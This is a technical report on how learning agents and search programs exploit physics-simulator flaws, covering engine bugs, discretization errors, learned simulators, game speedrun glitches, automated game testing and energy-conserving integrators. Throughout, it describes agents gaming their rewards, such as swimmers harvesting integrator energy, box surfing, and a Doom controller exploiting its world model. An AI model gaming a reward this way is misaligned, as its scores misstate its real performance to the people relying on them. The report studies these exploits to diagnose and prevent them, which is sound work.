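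Simulations usually leave out wear. Under the standard formula for ball bearings, doubling the load cuts a bearing's expected life to an eighth. A gait that doubles the load to gain 10 per cent more speed would look better in Spot's 20-second training trials, but could reduce a bearing's life from 1,000 hours to 125. Simulating hundreds of hours of wear in every trial would be impractical. Miller and colleagues instead penalised some of its likely causes, including hard footfalls, slipping feet and high joint torques. The weights given to these penalties are still partly guesswork unless someone measures how quickly the parts wear out.

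Wear weakens motors, so it can eventually become a limit. Tan and colleagues allowed for this by training with motor strengths from 80 to 120 per cent of normal. ANYmal's controllers kept working, unchanged, through more than three months of heavy use.

Some dangers have to be both modelled and penalised in training. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to jump up onto structures. When training didn't model the battery, the jump drew so much current that the real robot's voltage fell too low for it to keep operating. The researchers added a simulated battery whose voltage drops under load and recovers gradually, and adjusted it to match recordings of real jumps. They also penalised low voltage, and the failure did not occur in any later trial on the robot. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes,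 but the penalty could not have been applied without a simulated battery voltage.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the hide-and-seek play area originally had no edges, and hiders would grab a wall and run away behind it forever, since nothing in the simulation made them tire. The hide-and-seek researchers stopped this by enclosing the area and penalising agents for leaving it, but running still used no energy.

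### Carbon atoms in the same place

Omissions can also appear when a search leaves the range a formula was designed for. William Punch and a group of physicists ran the carbon search that put every atom at a single point. They were looking for new structures similar to buckyballs, which are hollow molecules. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists' energy formula was well tested but failed in this extreme case.

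Their account does not include the formula, but another common one, the Buckingham potential, can fail in the same way. One version gives the energy of two atoms as

E = e^(12(1 − r)) − 2/r⁶

where r is the distance between them, measured so that the ideal distance is 1. The first term pushes the atoms apart and the second pulls them together. At the ideal distance, the energy is −1. At half that distance it is about 275, so the atoms strongly repel each other, as real atoms do. But at a tenth of the distance it is about −2 million, because the attraction grows without limit while the repulsion does not.

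An ordinary simulation of atoms at moderate temperatures would rarely reveal this error, because the atoms would need a huge amount of energy to cross the region where they repel each other. An evolutionary search can move an atom straight to the other side, so a formula that has worked for years in simulations may fail almost immediately in a search.

The physicists changed their model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. The search then found more arrangements with very low energies, but these broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

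A search could instead reject any arrangement outside the range in which researchers have tested the formula, for example by setting a minimum distance between atoms and a maximum number of neighbours for each. This would rule out both known and unknown errors beyond that range. It could also rule out a real structure unlike any the researchers had tested, which is a serious disadvantage when the search is meant to find new structures. The researchers could keep the rejected arrangements in a separate list and recalculate their energies with a more accurate method.

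## Is an exploit a bug in the code or a consequence of the model?

The carbon search and Feldt's landing programs both got impossible scores. Feldt could fix his simulator by correcting the code, but the physicists needed different equations.

An exploit comes from the model rather than a bug in the code if a program that followed its specification exactly would still allow it. The model here includes the numerical method and the time step as well as the physics. Sims's twitching swimmers exploited the model, because even a correct implementation of explicit Euler adds energy.

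The distinction between a bug and a consequence of the model is only as clear as the simulator's specification, and few simulators have a complete one. For example, a contact solver might stop improving its guess after 50 iterations to save time, which lets a foot sink slowly into the floor. The solver has a bug if the specification requires it to solve the contact equations, but it is correct if the specification only requires 50 iterations.

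Watching an exploit rarely shows whether it comes from a bug in the code or from the model. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 500 video clips of physics failures in games by the physical law each appears to break. Gravity accounts for 40 per cent and Newton's laws for 28 per cent. In one clip, a police car hovers above a city street. A bug could have switched off gravity for the car. The hovering could also be a consequence of the model, because many engines deliberately stop updating bodies that seem to be at rest, and such a body can stay in the air after its support has gone.

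### Four tests, cheapest first

The easiest test is to refine the time step or grid. If the exploit still works, that points to a bug or the model's equations, but some bugs also fade as the step shrinks. For example, an engine might mishandle two collisions that fall within the same step. Collisions 3 milliseconds apart share a 10-millisecond step 70 per cent of the time but never share a 1-millisecond step, so refinement would make this bug look like discretization error.

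The rate at which the error shrinks is more informative. Halving the step should cut the global error of fourth-order Runge-Kutta about 16-fold. This method weights its four force evaluations in the ratio 1:2:2:1. If a programmer weighted them equally by mistake, the results would still converge on the right answer, but halving the step would cut the error only 4-fold. The check is reliable only for smooth motion, because an impact partway through a step can slow convergence even in correct code.

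If an agent's gain disappears when the simulator uses higher precision, usually 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, the gain probably depended on rounding or overflow. However, changing the number format can also change thresholds that programmers derived from it, like the one in PhysX's triangle test, and so hide a bug that rounding did not cause.

The third test compares the simulator with a second program that solves the same equations by the same method. If only one program shows the gain, one of them contains a bug. The two will not agree exactly, so the tester needs to know how much difference to expect. *DiffNeuSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of muscle-driven bodies, compares it with MuJoCo on a humanoid robot. After one 20-millisecond control step, the joint positions agreed to within single-precision rounding. After three seconds of identical motor commands, the two simulated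 robots were 0.31 millimetres apart. A disturbance about the size of a rounding error made DiffNeuSim's own results drift by a similar amount, so the difference gave no reason to suspect a bug.

A second implementation can also reveal unsuspected bugs. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* describes rebuilding the code of a published neural-network simulator for the ANYmal D robot. Running the original network through the new code revealed that the published evaluation script supplied each motor command one step late, which raised the network's one-step-ahead error by 55 per cent. If both programs show a gain, the likely cause is the equations or the method, unless both programmers copied the same mistake.

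The last test is to change the equations. For box surfing, for example, a researcher could add the missing backward push on the box and run the controller again. If the gain disappears, the omission probably caused it. But a new term can also hide a bug, as drag hid the energy that explicit Euler added to slow swimmers. It can make the task harder for every controller too, so the researcher should check that the suspected exploit loses much more performance than an ordinary controller does.

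### What PhyFu found in four engines

*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) used a fuzzer, a program that tests software on large numbers of generated inputs, to search for bugs in Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. These engines calculate gradients as well as motion. An optimizer uses a gradient to predict how a small change in the starting state would change the result.

PhyFu checks two laws. The first is that two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state under the same forces, so PhyFu looks for pairs of runs that begin clearly apart and end almost together. To check the second, which concerns the engine's gradients, PhyFu moves the starting state slightly and then follows those gradients to bring the final state back to where it was. If the gradients are correct, the remaining difference should shrink almost to zero.

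The first law fails if there is friction. Suppose friction slows sliding blocks by 2 metres per second every second. A block that starts at 2 metres per second stops after 1 metre. A second block that starts 0.75 metres ahead of it at 1 metre per second stops in the same place, so after one second both blocks are in the same state. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume no friction, which excludes most walking robots.

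Xiao and colleagues ran each engine on bouncing balls and on one other scene, such as a robot arm or a soft jumping body, with 10,000 inputs per scene. PhyFu flagged 5,932 of the 80,000 inputs, and they consider 341 of these possible false alarms. There may be more false alarms, because the tests also assume the motion is not chaotic, and the motion of balls that collide with each other usually becomes chaotic if they bounce for long enough.

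The total counts inputs, not bugs, and it combines wrong motion with wrong gradients. Of the 1,183 inputs flagged for Brax's bouncing balls, at most 284 had a wrong position or velocity. The distinction matters for exploits because wrong motion can inflate a candidate's score, while a wrong gradient usually misdirects the search.

With help from the engines' developers, Xiao and colleagues traced seven bugs. One made Nimble apply each impulse (force multiplied by time) twice when several objects collided at once. If a 1-kilogram ball moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest and no energy is lost, the correct impulse stops the first ball and sends the second off at 2 metres per second. Applying it twice sends the first ball back at 2 metres per second and the second forward at 4, which raises the total energy from 2 joules to 10. Xiao and colleagues write that the bug doubled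 the total momentum, but equal and opposite impulses leave total momentum unchanged however often the engine applies them, so the impulses may also have been unequal. Either way, a search rewarded for launching a ball could score higher by making several collisions happen at once.

It is unclear whether Brax's handling of contact was a bug or a consequence of its model. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each step. Xiao and colleagues call this an error, and a user had complained that it spoiled training. But many engines do this by design, and Brax's developers described it as "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

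The bugs described in Taichi and Warp affected gradients. Taichi's compiler, which translates simulation code into machine instructions, handled one loop instruction correctly for the motion but wrongly for the gradients. The physics code was correct, so reading it would not have revealed the bug. Warp stored parts of earlier calculations for reuse, which sometimes broke the gradient chain and left some gradients at zero.

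Gradients can also be wrong even when the code has no bugs. According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, realistic hard contacts require stiff settings, which cause automatic differentiation to give incorrect gradients. Automatic differentiation differentiates the program's own steps, so it can compute their gradient exactly and still get the wrong gradient for the continuous motion they approximate. Adaptive time steps greatly improve the gradients, which suggests that discretization causes the errors.

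Developers had fixed two of the seven bugs by the time Xiao and colleagues published, and some of the affected software has since been replaced. Brax's developers now maintain only its training code and send users who need physics to newer versions of MuJoCo. According to Warp's *Changelog*, developers removed its simulation module in November 2025 in favour of a separate engine called Newton. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* announced Newton 1.0 in 2026. But similar bugs keep appearing. Later releases of Warp fixed a bug in a loop instruction much like Taichi's and an error in how the compiler ordered gradient code.

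### Why disagreement between engines proves little

Xiao and colleagues considered running the same scene in several engines and looking for disagreements, but rejected this for two reasons. First, engines may use different equations for the same thing. For example, two common models of an elastic solid give different internal stresses. Second, engines may solve the same equations differently. Implicit Euler, for example, removes energy that semi-implicit Euler keeps.

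*RFW-W* (2026) tested 2,257 virtual objects in four engines, dropping each from three heights and in five orientations. Each object had the same physical properties and collision shapes in every engine, and passed if most of its drops stayed within limits on movement, rotation and overlap. For 81 per cent of the objects, the result was the same in all four engines. The others, more than 400, passed in some engines and failed in others. This disagreement alone doesn't show which engine was wrong or whether any had a bug.

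Different engines can also produce similar results that are all wrong. *GAUGE* (2026) compared three engines with measurements of real objects, including a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass a blow from one end to the other. The engines Isaac Sim and Newton transferred momentum only 20 and 26 per cent as efficiently as the real cradle, and the third engine, Genesis, failed to produce a valid run. When several rigid balls touch at once, conservation of momentum and energy gives two equations for three or more unknown speeds, so an engine has to add another rule. A poor rule can cause such results even when the code has no bugs. However, applying an impulse twice can turn 2 joules into 10, which no reasonable rule would do.

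### What developers report

Bug reports suggest that most faults in robot simulation are ordinary programming mistakes. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, examined 885 bugs from 80 projects for AI-controlled robots. They assigned 657 to four core categories: perception, interaction, control and simulation. Simulation was the largest, with 230 bugs.

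The most common type of simulation bug, with 168 of the 230 cases, was "physical-feature modeling incompleteness". Of these, 147 had ordinary causes, such as wrong assignments, missing access checks or misused library functions, even though the name suggests model omission. Across all 230 bugs, 189 had ordinary causes, and Liao and colleagues attributed only 8 to inadequate or flawed modelling of the physical world.

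The study by Liao and colleagues doesn't show that most exploits are programming mistakes, because it counted a bug only if it had an undesirable or harmful symptom. Developers are less likely to report a missing torque limit that lets a robot run faster, since it looks like a success.

### Simulators learned from data

A simulator learned from recordings has no equations of motion to check its code against. Its errors come mostly from gaps in the data, rather than from coding mistakes or approximations an engineer chose.

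In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict the video game Doom, then trained a small controller to play inside the predicted game. In their account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller extinguished it by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The controller could also read the predictor's hidden internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that caused the predictor to make errors.

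The November 2026 audit of the ANYmal D simulator shows how little the four tests reveal about such errors. The controllers that fell in every test in a MuJoCo model of the robot had earned predicted scores of 3.79 to 5.13 inside three of the rebuilt networks, compared with 2.07 for a controller trained in the original network. A mistake in the rebuild is unlikely to explain this result, because the rebuilt code matched the original's outputs and gradients exactly. Rounding is also an unlikely explanation, because storing the rebuilt networks' weights with half as many bits made no measurable difference to their predictions.

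Making the network more accurate is the nearest equivalent to shortening the time step, but it did not reliably help. The auditor trained 18 copies of the original network further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted that model's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that failed to walk. A shorter time step usually reduces error throughout a smooth motion, whereas further training reduces error mainly on states like those in the data, and a controller can reach states unlike those.

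A more promising check was to take a controller already known to walk and run it inside each network. Two measures of its performance ranked the original network and its 18 copies in much the same order as the controllers trained in them, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79. But all 19 networks share one ancestor, so the check may mainly measure how far each has moved from it. The audit also covers only one robot and includes no hardware tests.

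Another fault in the network came from a formula. The network predicts its own uncertainty, σ, as well as the next state. On average, its training penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

where μ is the prediction and y is the true value. The penalty is smallest when σ is zero, so training pushes the network towards reporting no uncertainty, whatever the data. One step ahead, the original network's σ was 1,827 times smaller than its error. The code computes this formula correctly. Controller training uses a different measure of uncertainty, but a safety proof that relied on σ would be badly overconfident.

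### What verified code would remove

Verified code is proven to compute what its specification states, so whether verification prevents an exploit depends on the specification. The twitching swimmers would move just as fast in a simulator proven to implement explicit Euler. Their exploit would fail if the simulator were instead proven to keep the simulated motion within a millimetre of the exact solution.

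| Exploit or fault | Would verified code remove it? |
|---|---|
| Invalid brake pressures in Feldt's simulator | Yes, if the specification covers invalid numbers |
| Doubled impulses in Nimble | Yes |
| Wrong gradients from Taichi's compiler | Only if the proof covers the compiler |
| Passing through a wall between steps | Only if the specification requires checking the whole path |
| Energy from twitching | Only if the specification limits the integration error |
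| Box surfing, impossible motor torque, carbon atoms at one point | No, because the equations allow them |
| Extinguished fireballs | No, because the trained network predicts them |

Verification would also make the remaining exploits easier to diagnose. If a proof has ruled out coding errors, a tester who finds an impossible score can start by checking the time step, the equations or the training data.

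## What do speedrunners and automated game testers show?

Most action games contain a physics simulator, and players have spent decades searching some of these simulators for exploits. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as quickly as possible, so they value any fault that makes a character faster or lets it pass through a wall. Their search is an optimization like those described so far, except that people do most of it.

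In a tool-assisted run, players construct the fastest sequence of inputs they can instead of performing it live. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, lets them advance the game one frame at a time, save the state, try an input, and go back if the result is worse. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains why this works on the Nintendo Entertainment System. The emulation is completely deterministic and a game can read the controller only once per frame, so one byte per frame is enough to record a whole game and replay it exactly.

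The search can be very thorough. On TASVideos, a team describes its run of the 1996 game Super Mario 64. For one short stretch, the team worked out the lowest speed at which Mario could punch near a corner without hitting the wall, then looked for a starting speed that would leave him just above it. This saved one frame, a thirtieth of a second. The team also required the run to work on a real console, so it could not rely on errors in the emulator, which is itself a simulator.

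### A speed limit in one direction

Super Mario 64's best-known exploit is the backwards long jump. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* shows the code responsible. When Mario starts a long jump, the game multiplies his forward speed by 1.5 and caps the result at 48 units per frame. Backward speed is negative, so it never exceeds the cap, however fast he moves backward.

Drag normally keeps backward speed to about 16 units per frame. But if a staircase, slope or low ceiling interrupts the jump, Mario can jump again before drag has removed the added speed. If drag removed none of that speed, ten jumps would take him from −16 to about −920 units per frame, and 24 jumps to about −269,000, more than 5,000 times the forward limit.

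This is an error of the fourth class, unmodelled energy or force, because the rule creates speed from nothing and omits a limit. A shorter time step would not correct it, since the multiplication happens once per jump. The same omission occurs when Mario rides a shell, where the code limits his forward speed to 64 but sets no backward limit.

Nintendo removed the backwards long jump, which let players build up excessive speed, in a later Japanese release that was also the basis of a 2020 re-release. GoNintendo reported that players of the 2020 version soon found another way to build up speed, by repeatedly kicking off walls.

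### Floors where there is no level

At very high speeds, Mario can reach what players call parallel universes. The game stores his position as a floating-point number but converts it to a 16-bit integer to look for the floor beneath him. These integers run from −32,768 to 32,767, and values outside that range wrap around. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* gives the example of a coordinate of 40,000, which becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. If the real level has a floor at −25,536, Mario can stand at 40,000, far outside the level. The floors therefore repeat every 65,536 units, but the walls do not, because the game checks them with the original floating-point position.

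The game divides each frame's movement into four steps and cancels the movement if a step ends where there is no floor. At a speed of 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units per frame, every step ends on a copy of the same spot. Mario also passes through any walls between those spots, as in tunnelling. Both errors belong to the third class, discretization and floating point.

The conversion also has a small effect at ordinary speeds. It drops the fractional part of the position, so a floor can extend up to one unit past the wall below it. At such a spot, according to The Cutting Room Floor, Mario can snap up to a ledge from 78 units below instead of the usual 30.

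Speedrunners had long wanted to skip a boss fight by opening an underwater door in the castle moat, but the shape of the level seemed to make that impossible. In 2015 Tyler Kehne identified the parallel-universe glitch and realized that it might help. The team finished a run using it 20 years after the game's American release. They had to take precautions because the original console, unlike some emulators, can crash when a position or speed is too large to convert.

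Other faults take even more patience to reveal. GamesRadar's *Behold, a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34-frame loop repeated* describes how rounding errors can move a rolling log through a cliff if a player repeats a 34-frame movement 2.8 million times. This takes 36 days, and nobody has found a use for the glitch.

### Pushing sideways in mid-air

In id Software's Quake games, players can exceed the normal running speed by jumping repeatedly while steering at an angle, a technique called strafe jumping. The relevant code from Quake III Arena (1999) appears in an article by Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin, in *What is Strafe Jumping?*. In each frame, the game adds speed in the direction the player is pressing:

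added speed = the smaller of a × h × w and w − v·d

Here w is the speed limit, h is the length of the frame, a is an acceleration setting, v is the player's velocity and d is the direction pressed. The term v·d is the part of the velocity in that direction, so the game limits only that part, not the player's total speed.

Suppose w is 320 units per second, a is 1 and a frame lasts 8 milliseconds, so the game can add up to 2.56 units per second each frame. A player running straight ahead at 320 gains nothing, because v·d already equals the limit. If a player moving at 640 steers 61 degrees away from the direction of travel, v·d is about 310, which is far enough below the limit for the game to add the full 2.56. Total speed then rises by about 1.24. With perfect aim, a player could go from 320 to 640 in about 1.5 seconds of air time.

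Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin attribute the exploit to a miscalculation of friction, but the function they print does not calculate friction. KZ-Rush's *We're going to understand strafes physics using open source*, which analyses similar code, gives the explanation above. Friction still matters because it would slow a player who stayed on the ground. Early Quake players benefited from a related zigzag without knowing why it worked. Speed Demos Archive's *Step aside* calls the gain "a mystery to us" and guesses that friction is involved.

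This error also belongs to the fourth class. Like the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes, the player can push without anything to push against. Shorter frames would not help, because each frame would add less speed but there would be more frames.

The same source file contains a correct version of the rule, switched off, with a comment that it avoids the bug "but feels bad". John Carmack, id's lead programmer, disliked strafe jumping and tried to stop it in June 1999 by forcing a quarter-second delay between jumps. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News*, he undid the change a few hours later because it had side effects he disliked. Players had also objected to the change. Level designers then built maps around strafe jumping. On one map, a difficult jump lets players reach a powerful weapon in under 3 seconds instead of 10 to 15.

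### Higher jumps at the right frame rate

Another Quake III exploit comes from rounding. A jump starts at 270 units per second and gravity is 800 units per second squared, so a player should rise 270²/(2 × 800) = 45.6 units. But the game rounds velocity to a whole number every frame, and the frame rate depends on the player's computer. At 125 frames a second, gravity should reduce the velocity by 6.4 per frame. Because the velocity is already a whole number, rounding makes the reduction 6 every time, and the errors add up over the jump.

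| Frames per second | Correct loss of speed per frame | Loss after rounding | Effective gravity | Jump height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 8.8 | 9 | 818 | 44.6 |
| 125 | 6.4 | 6 | 750 | 48.6 |
| 333 | 2.4 | 2 | 667 | 54.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 1,000 | 36.5 |

These figures agree with what players report. OpenArena Wiki's *Game physics*, about a game built on the same engine, says jumps are higher at 125 frames a second than at 90. *Q3 physics* finds the lowest effective gravity at 333 frames a second. *The DEFINITIVE fps physics post cloned*, Survivor's repost of an explanation from 2000, identifies the rounding but recommends the wrong frame rates. It lists 170 among the best, but a player replied that a jump that failed at 170 worked at 125.

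This exploit belongs to the third class. Like the error from rounding distant positions, its error does not shrink steadily as the time step gets shorter. Going from 125 to 333 frames a second makes the jump less accurate, and at 1,000 the jump is wrong in the opposite direction. Above 1,600 frames a second, the speed lost in each frame would round to zero and gravity would have no effect.

OpenArena's developers fixed the error by keeping the fractions. Every player now jumps the same height, but some jumps on older maps became impossible because the maps' designers had relied on the extra height. Xonotic's *Compensate for Q3 frametime-dependent gravity in configs and jump pad code* describes how that game's developers instead adjusted its jump pads to reproduce the 125-frame error on old Quake III maps, since players could otherwise hit the side of a pillar rather than land on it.

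### What automatic searches found

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy to play eight Atari games. The program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, played a game with each, and combined the 50 best into the next network. Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

In Q*bert, the player scores by hopping around a pyramid of platforms. One of the evolved networks finished the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the second level. The previous best score was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues, who add that even the original developers of Q*bert did not know of the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

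The exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues played 30 games with the same network, varying only a short random delay at the start, and 22 games ended with low scores. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, so they do not seem to have found the bug. Nobody has explained the cause, but the fault appears to be in the game's rules rather than its physics, so it does not fit any of the four classes.

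NERO, a game released in 2005, had a physics exploit during development. Players trained robots that evolved while the game was running, and could place walls to teach them to go around obstacles. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the bug, but walking up a wall suggests a contact error. After the developers fixed it, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

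Murphy's program could play many Nintendo games without being told their rules. It first searched a recording of a person playing for memory values that tended to rise, such as the score. It compared some values in order of importance, which is the "lexicographic ordering" in his title. Reaching level 1 of world 2 therefore counted as progress from level 4 of world 1, even though the level number had fallen. The program then searched for button presses that raised these values. Murphy lists exploiting bugs among its abilities.

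A score computed from a game's memory can be exploited. Murphy mentions a famous trick in Super Mario Bros. that leaves the number 36 where the game stores the current world. The game has no world 36 and displays garbage, but a program that treats a higher world number as progress would count the trick as a success.

### Testing games on purpose

Game studios now use such searches to find faults before release. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues tested the idea at Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They rewarded simulated players for approaching a goal and penalized them equally for moving away. In one test level, they left out the data that made a wall solid. Scripted players, which followed a map of approved routes, never found the shortcut through the wall, but the trained players learned to use it.

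Bergdahl and colleagues also planted five spots where a player would get stuck. Plotting where the players ran out of time revealed all five. Early in training the players wandered over most of the level, but by the end they kept close to the best route. A search that keeps only its best player could therefore miss faults that slow players down. Bergdahl and colleagues recommend using learned players alongside scripted ones. Electronic Arts did this in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space, where, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), learned players handled difficult navigation and scripted ones did the rest.

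Reinforcement learning also tends to settle on one exploit and repeat it. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, addressed this by training a group of players to find different ways to score in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In one experiment, the players found six ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper, similar to those human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. However, these are weaknesses in the goalkeeper's behaviour, so they reveal little about the game's physics.

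Language models can test games without any training on them. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports that its agents found more bugs than human testers in two commercial online games, including four bugs that earlier methods had missed. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), two language models, Astra and Argon, each found 31 of 48 planted bugs. Astra also found 11 unplanted bugs.

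Planted bugs allow a rough estimate of how many others remain. If Astra found 65 per cent of the unplanted bugs, as it did of the planted ones, there were about 17 unplanted bugs and it missed six. The true number is probably higher, because bugs that survive development tend to be harder to find than planted ones.

### How far the comparison goes

Games provide strong evidence that long use does not reveal every flaw. Super Mario 64 had been out for 19 years, and millions of people had played it, before Kehne identified parallel universes. Ordinary players had no reason to jump backwards up a staircase until they were moving thousands of times faster than normal. The physicists' carbon formula likewise worked well until a search tried arrangements far outside its tested range.

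Researchers are probably attached to old errors too. If they correct a benchmark's physics, they can no longer compare new scores with old ones, much as OpenArena's players lost their jumps.

The number of flaws in games, however, does not indicate how many to expect in an engineering model. Game developers want movement to look plausible and feel good, and may keep an error that helps. Carmack wrote that "none of the quake physics are remotely close to real world physics". By his figures, a Quake II player accelerates from rest to 27 miles per hour in a thirtieth of a second, about 37 times the acceleration of gravity, which an engineer would reject.

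Robotics simulators fall somewhere in between, because most use time-stepping methods that came from games and computer graphics. Researchers could plant known faults in one of these simulators and count how many a search finds. This would give a better estimate of the simulator's hidden flaws than any count from games.

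## Do integrators that conserve energy and momentum prevent exploits?

Structure-preserving integrators, which keep a property of the true motion exactly or almost exactly, can prevent some of the many exploits that depend on energy or momentum created by simulator error. Such an integrator would have stopped Sims's twitching swimmers from gaining energy without limit. But most of the mathematical guarantees apply to systems without motors, and an agent that has motors can sometimes get around them.

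### What semi-implicit Euler conserves

The simplest structure-preserving integrator is semi-implicit Euler, which many robotics engines already use. For a limb that swings like a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω, one step computes the new values V and X:

V = v − hω²x  
X = x + hV

The energy, which is proportional to v² + ω²x², changes a little at every step. A slightly different quantity never changes:

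v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

Substituting the new values confirms this. The expression becomes V² + ω²X² − hω²XV, and its last two terms equal ω²X(X − hV). Since X − hV = x, they simplify to ω²Xx = ω²x² + hω²xV. Adding V² gives ω²x² + V(V + hω²x). Since V + hω²x = v, the total is ω²x² + Vv, which equals the original expression, ω²x² + v² − hω²xv.

The extra term is at most hω/2 times v² + ω²x², so the energy stays within a fixed band however many steps the simulator takes. For the limb that swings five times a second, with h = 0.01 seconds, hω/2 is 0.157, so the highest energy is at most 1.157/0.843 = 1.37 times the lowest.

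Beyond the stability limit of hω = 2, the integrator still conserves the same quantity exactly, but that quantity no longer limits the energy. Its negative term can grow as fast as the positive ones, so x and v can both increase forever while the total stays the same. A proof that an integrator conserves a quantity is therefore useful only if that quantity bounds the motion.

Semi-implicit Euler is also called symplectic Euler. For a single swinging limb, "symplectic" means that if a set of starting states covers some area on a graph of position against momentum, the states the integrator computes from them cover the same area. *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (Vivek, Martin de Diego and Banavar, 2026) shows that explicit Euler enlarges this area at every step, implicit Euler shrinks it, and symplectic Euler leaves it unchanged.

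### Solving a nearby problem exactly

Most mechanical systems are more complicated than a spring, and nobody can write down an exact conserved quantity for them. Mathematicians instead use backward error analysis. They look for a slightly different equation, called the modified equation, whose exact solution passes through the computed points. *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration* illustrates this with a particle moving between two valleys.

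For a symplectic method, the modified equation also describes a mechanical system, whose energy differs from the true energy by an amount that shrinks with the time step. For a spring with unit mass, this modified energy is half the conserved expression above. In general it is a series that has to be cut off, so the method conserves it only approximately, but over a very long time. Reich (1999) describes how backward error analysis shows that symplectic methods conserve energy over exponentially long periods.

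The analysis assumes that the time step is short compared with the fastest vibration in the system. Hairer warns in *Important Aspects of Geometric Numerical Integration* that the theory does not hold for stiff systems with fast oscillations. Many robot models are stiff, so the guarantee may not cover them.

### Energy, momentum or symplectic structure

Variational integrators are symplectic methods that also conserve momentum. They are based on a principle of mechanics about the action, which is kinetic minus potential energy, added up over time. The principle is that a tiny change to the true path leaves the action unchanged to first order. A variational integrator replaces the continuous total with a sum over time steps and computes positions for which tiny changes leave that sum unchanged to first order.

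A variational integrator computes motion from a sum over time steps called the discrete action. If moving the whole system sideways does not change this sum, the integrator conserves linear momentum, and if rotating the system does not change it, the integrator conserves angular momentum. *Constructing equivalence-preserving Dirac variational integrators with forces* (2017) calls this a discrete Noether's theorem. With fixed time steps, the energy can still vary within a band.

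Energy–momentum integrators conserve the energy itself. For a body of unit mass with potential energy U, one version moves the body at the average of its old and new velocities and uses the force

F = −(U(X) − U(x)) / (X − x)

The kinetic energy then changes by F × (X − x), which is exactly the potential energy lost. But the unknown position X appears on both sides, so the program has to solve an equation at every step. *On the design of energy-decaying momentum-conserving integrator for nonlinear dynamics* (2022) proves that one such method, the LaBudde–Greenspan integrator, conserves energy. The paper also presents three variants that conserve momentum but are designed to lose some energy. As with implicit Euler, an agent rewarded for stopping a vibration could exploit that loss.

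Under the Ge–Marsden theorem, a method with a fixed time step cannot preserve energy, momentum and symplectic structure together unless the system is integrable (*Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems*, 2018). Integrable roughly means that the system has enough conserved quantities to determine its motion, and most systems don't. According to *Energy conserving nonholonomic integrators*, a method that preserved all three would have to follow the system's exact path, with errors only in when the system reaches each point, and a general-purpose integrator cannot find the exact path of a tumbling robot.

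Varying the time step may get around the theorem, but this is disputed. Kane, Marsden and Ortiz designed an integrator that chooses each step to conserve energy too, and *Variational integrators and time-dependent lagrangian systems* describes it as symplectic and as conserving both energy and momentum. *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* argues that the theorem still applies, because treating time as an extra coordinate turns a variable-step method into a fixed-step one.

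This dispute matters little for preventing exploits, because a small energy error that stays within fixed bounds gives an optimizer little to exploit. The more serious problem is that all of these results assume the equations stay the same, and a controller changes them while the simulation runs.

### An agent that switches a spring

The following example is this report's own calculation, not a published exploit. It uses semi-implicit Euler to simulate a 1-kilogram limb on a spring whose stiffness an agent can adjust. The agent sets the stiffness to ω₁² for one phase and ω₂² for the other. After the second phase, the limb is back at its starting position and velocity, and the cycle repeats.

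Changing the stiffness of a stretched spring takes or releases energy. At position x, the motor that adjusts the spring does work equal to ½ × (new stiffness − old stiffness) × x². On a real machine without friction, the motor's total work over a cycle would be zero, because the limb ends the cycle in the same state it started in.

In the simulator, each phase conserves its own modified energy. The true energy therefore changes during a phase by ½hω² times the change in xv. Since the limb returns to its starting state, xv changes by equal and opposite amounts in the two phases, and the integrator adds

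spurious energy per cycle = ½h(ω₁² − ω₂²) × (change in xv during the first phase)

Suppose the spring is soft (100 newtons per metre) while the limb is more than 10 centimetres out on one side, and stiff (400 newtons per metre) otherwise. The limb passes the 10-centimetre point at about 1 metre per second in both directions, so xv falls from 0.1 to −0.1 during the soft phase. With h = 0.01 seconds, the integrator adds about 0.3 joules per cycle. A cycle takes about 0.4 seconds, so the limb acts as a power source of roughly 0.7 watts.

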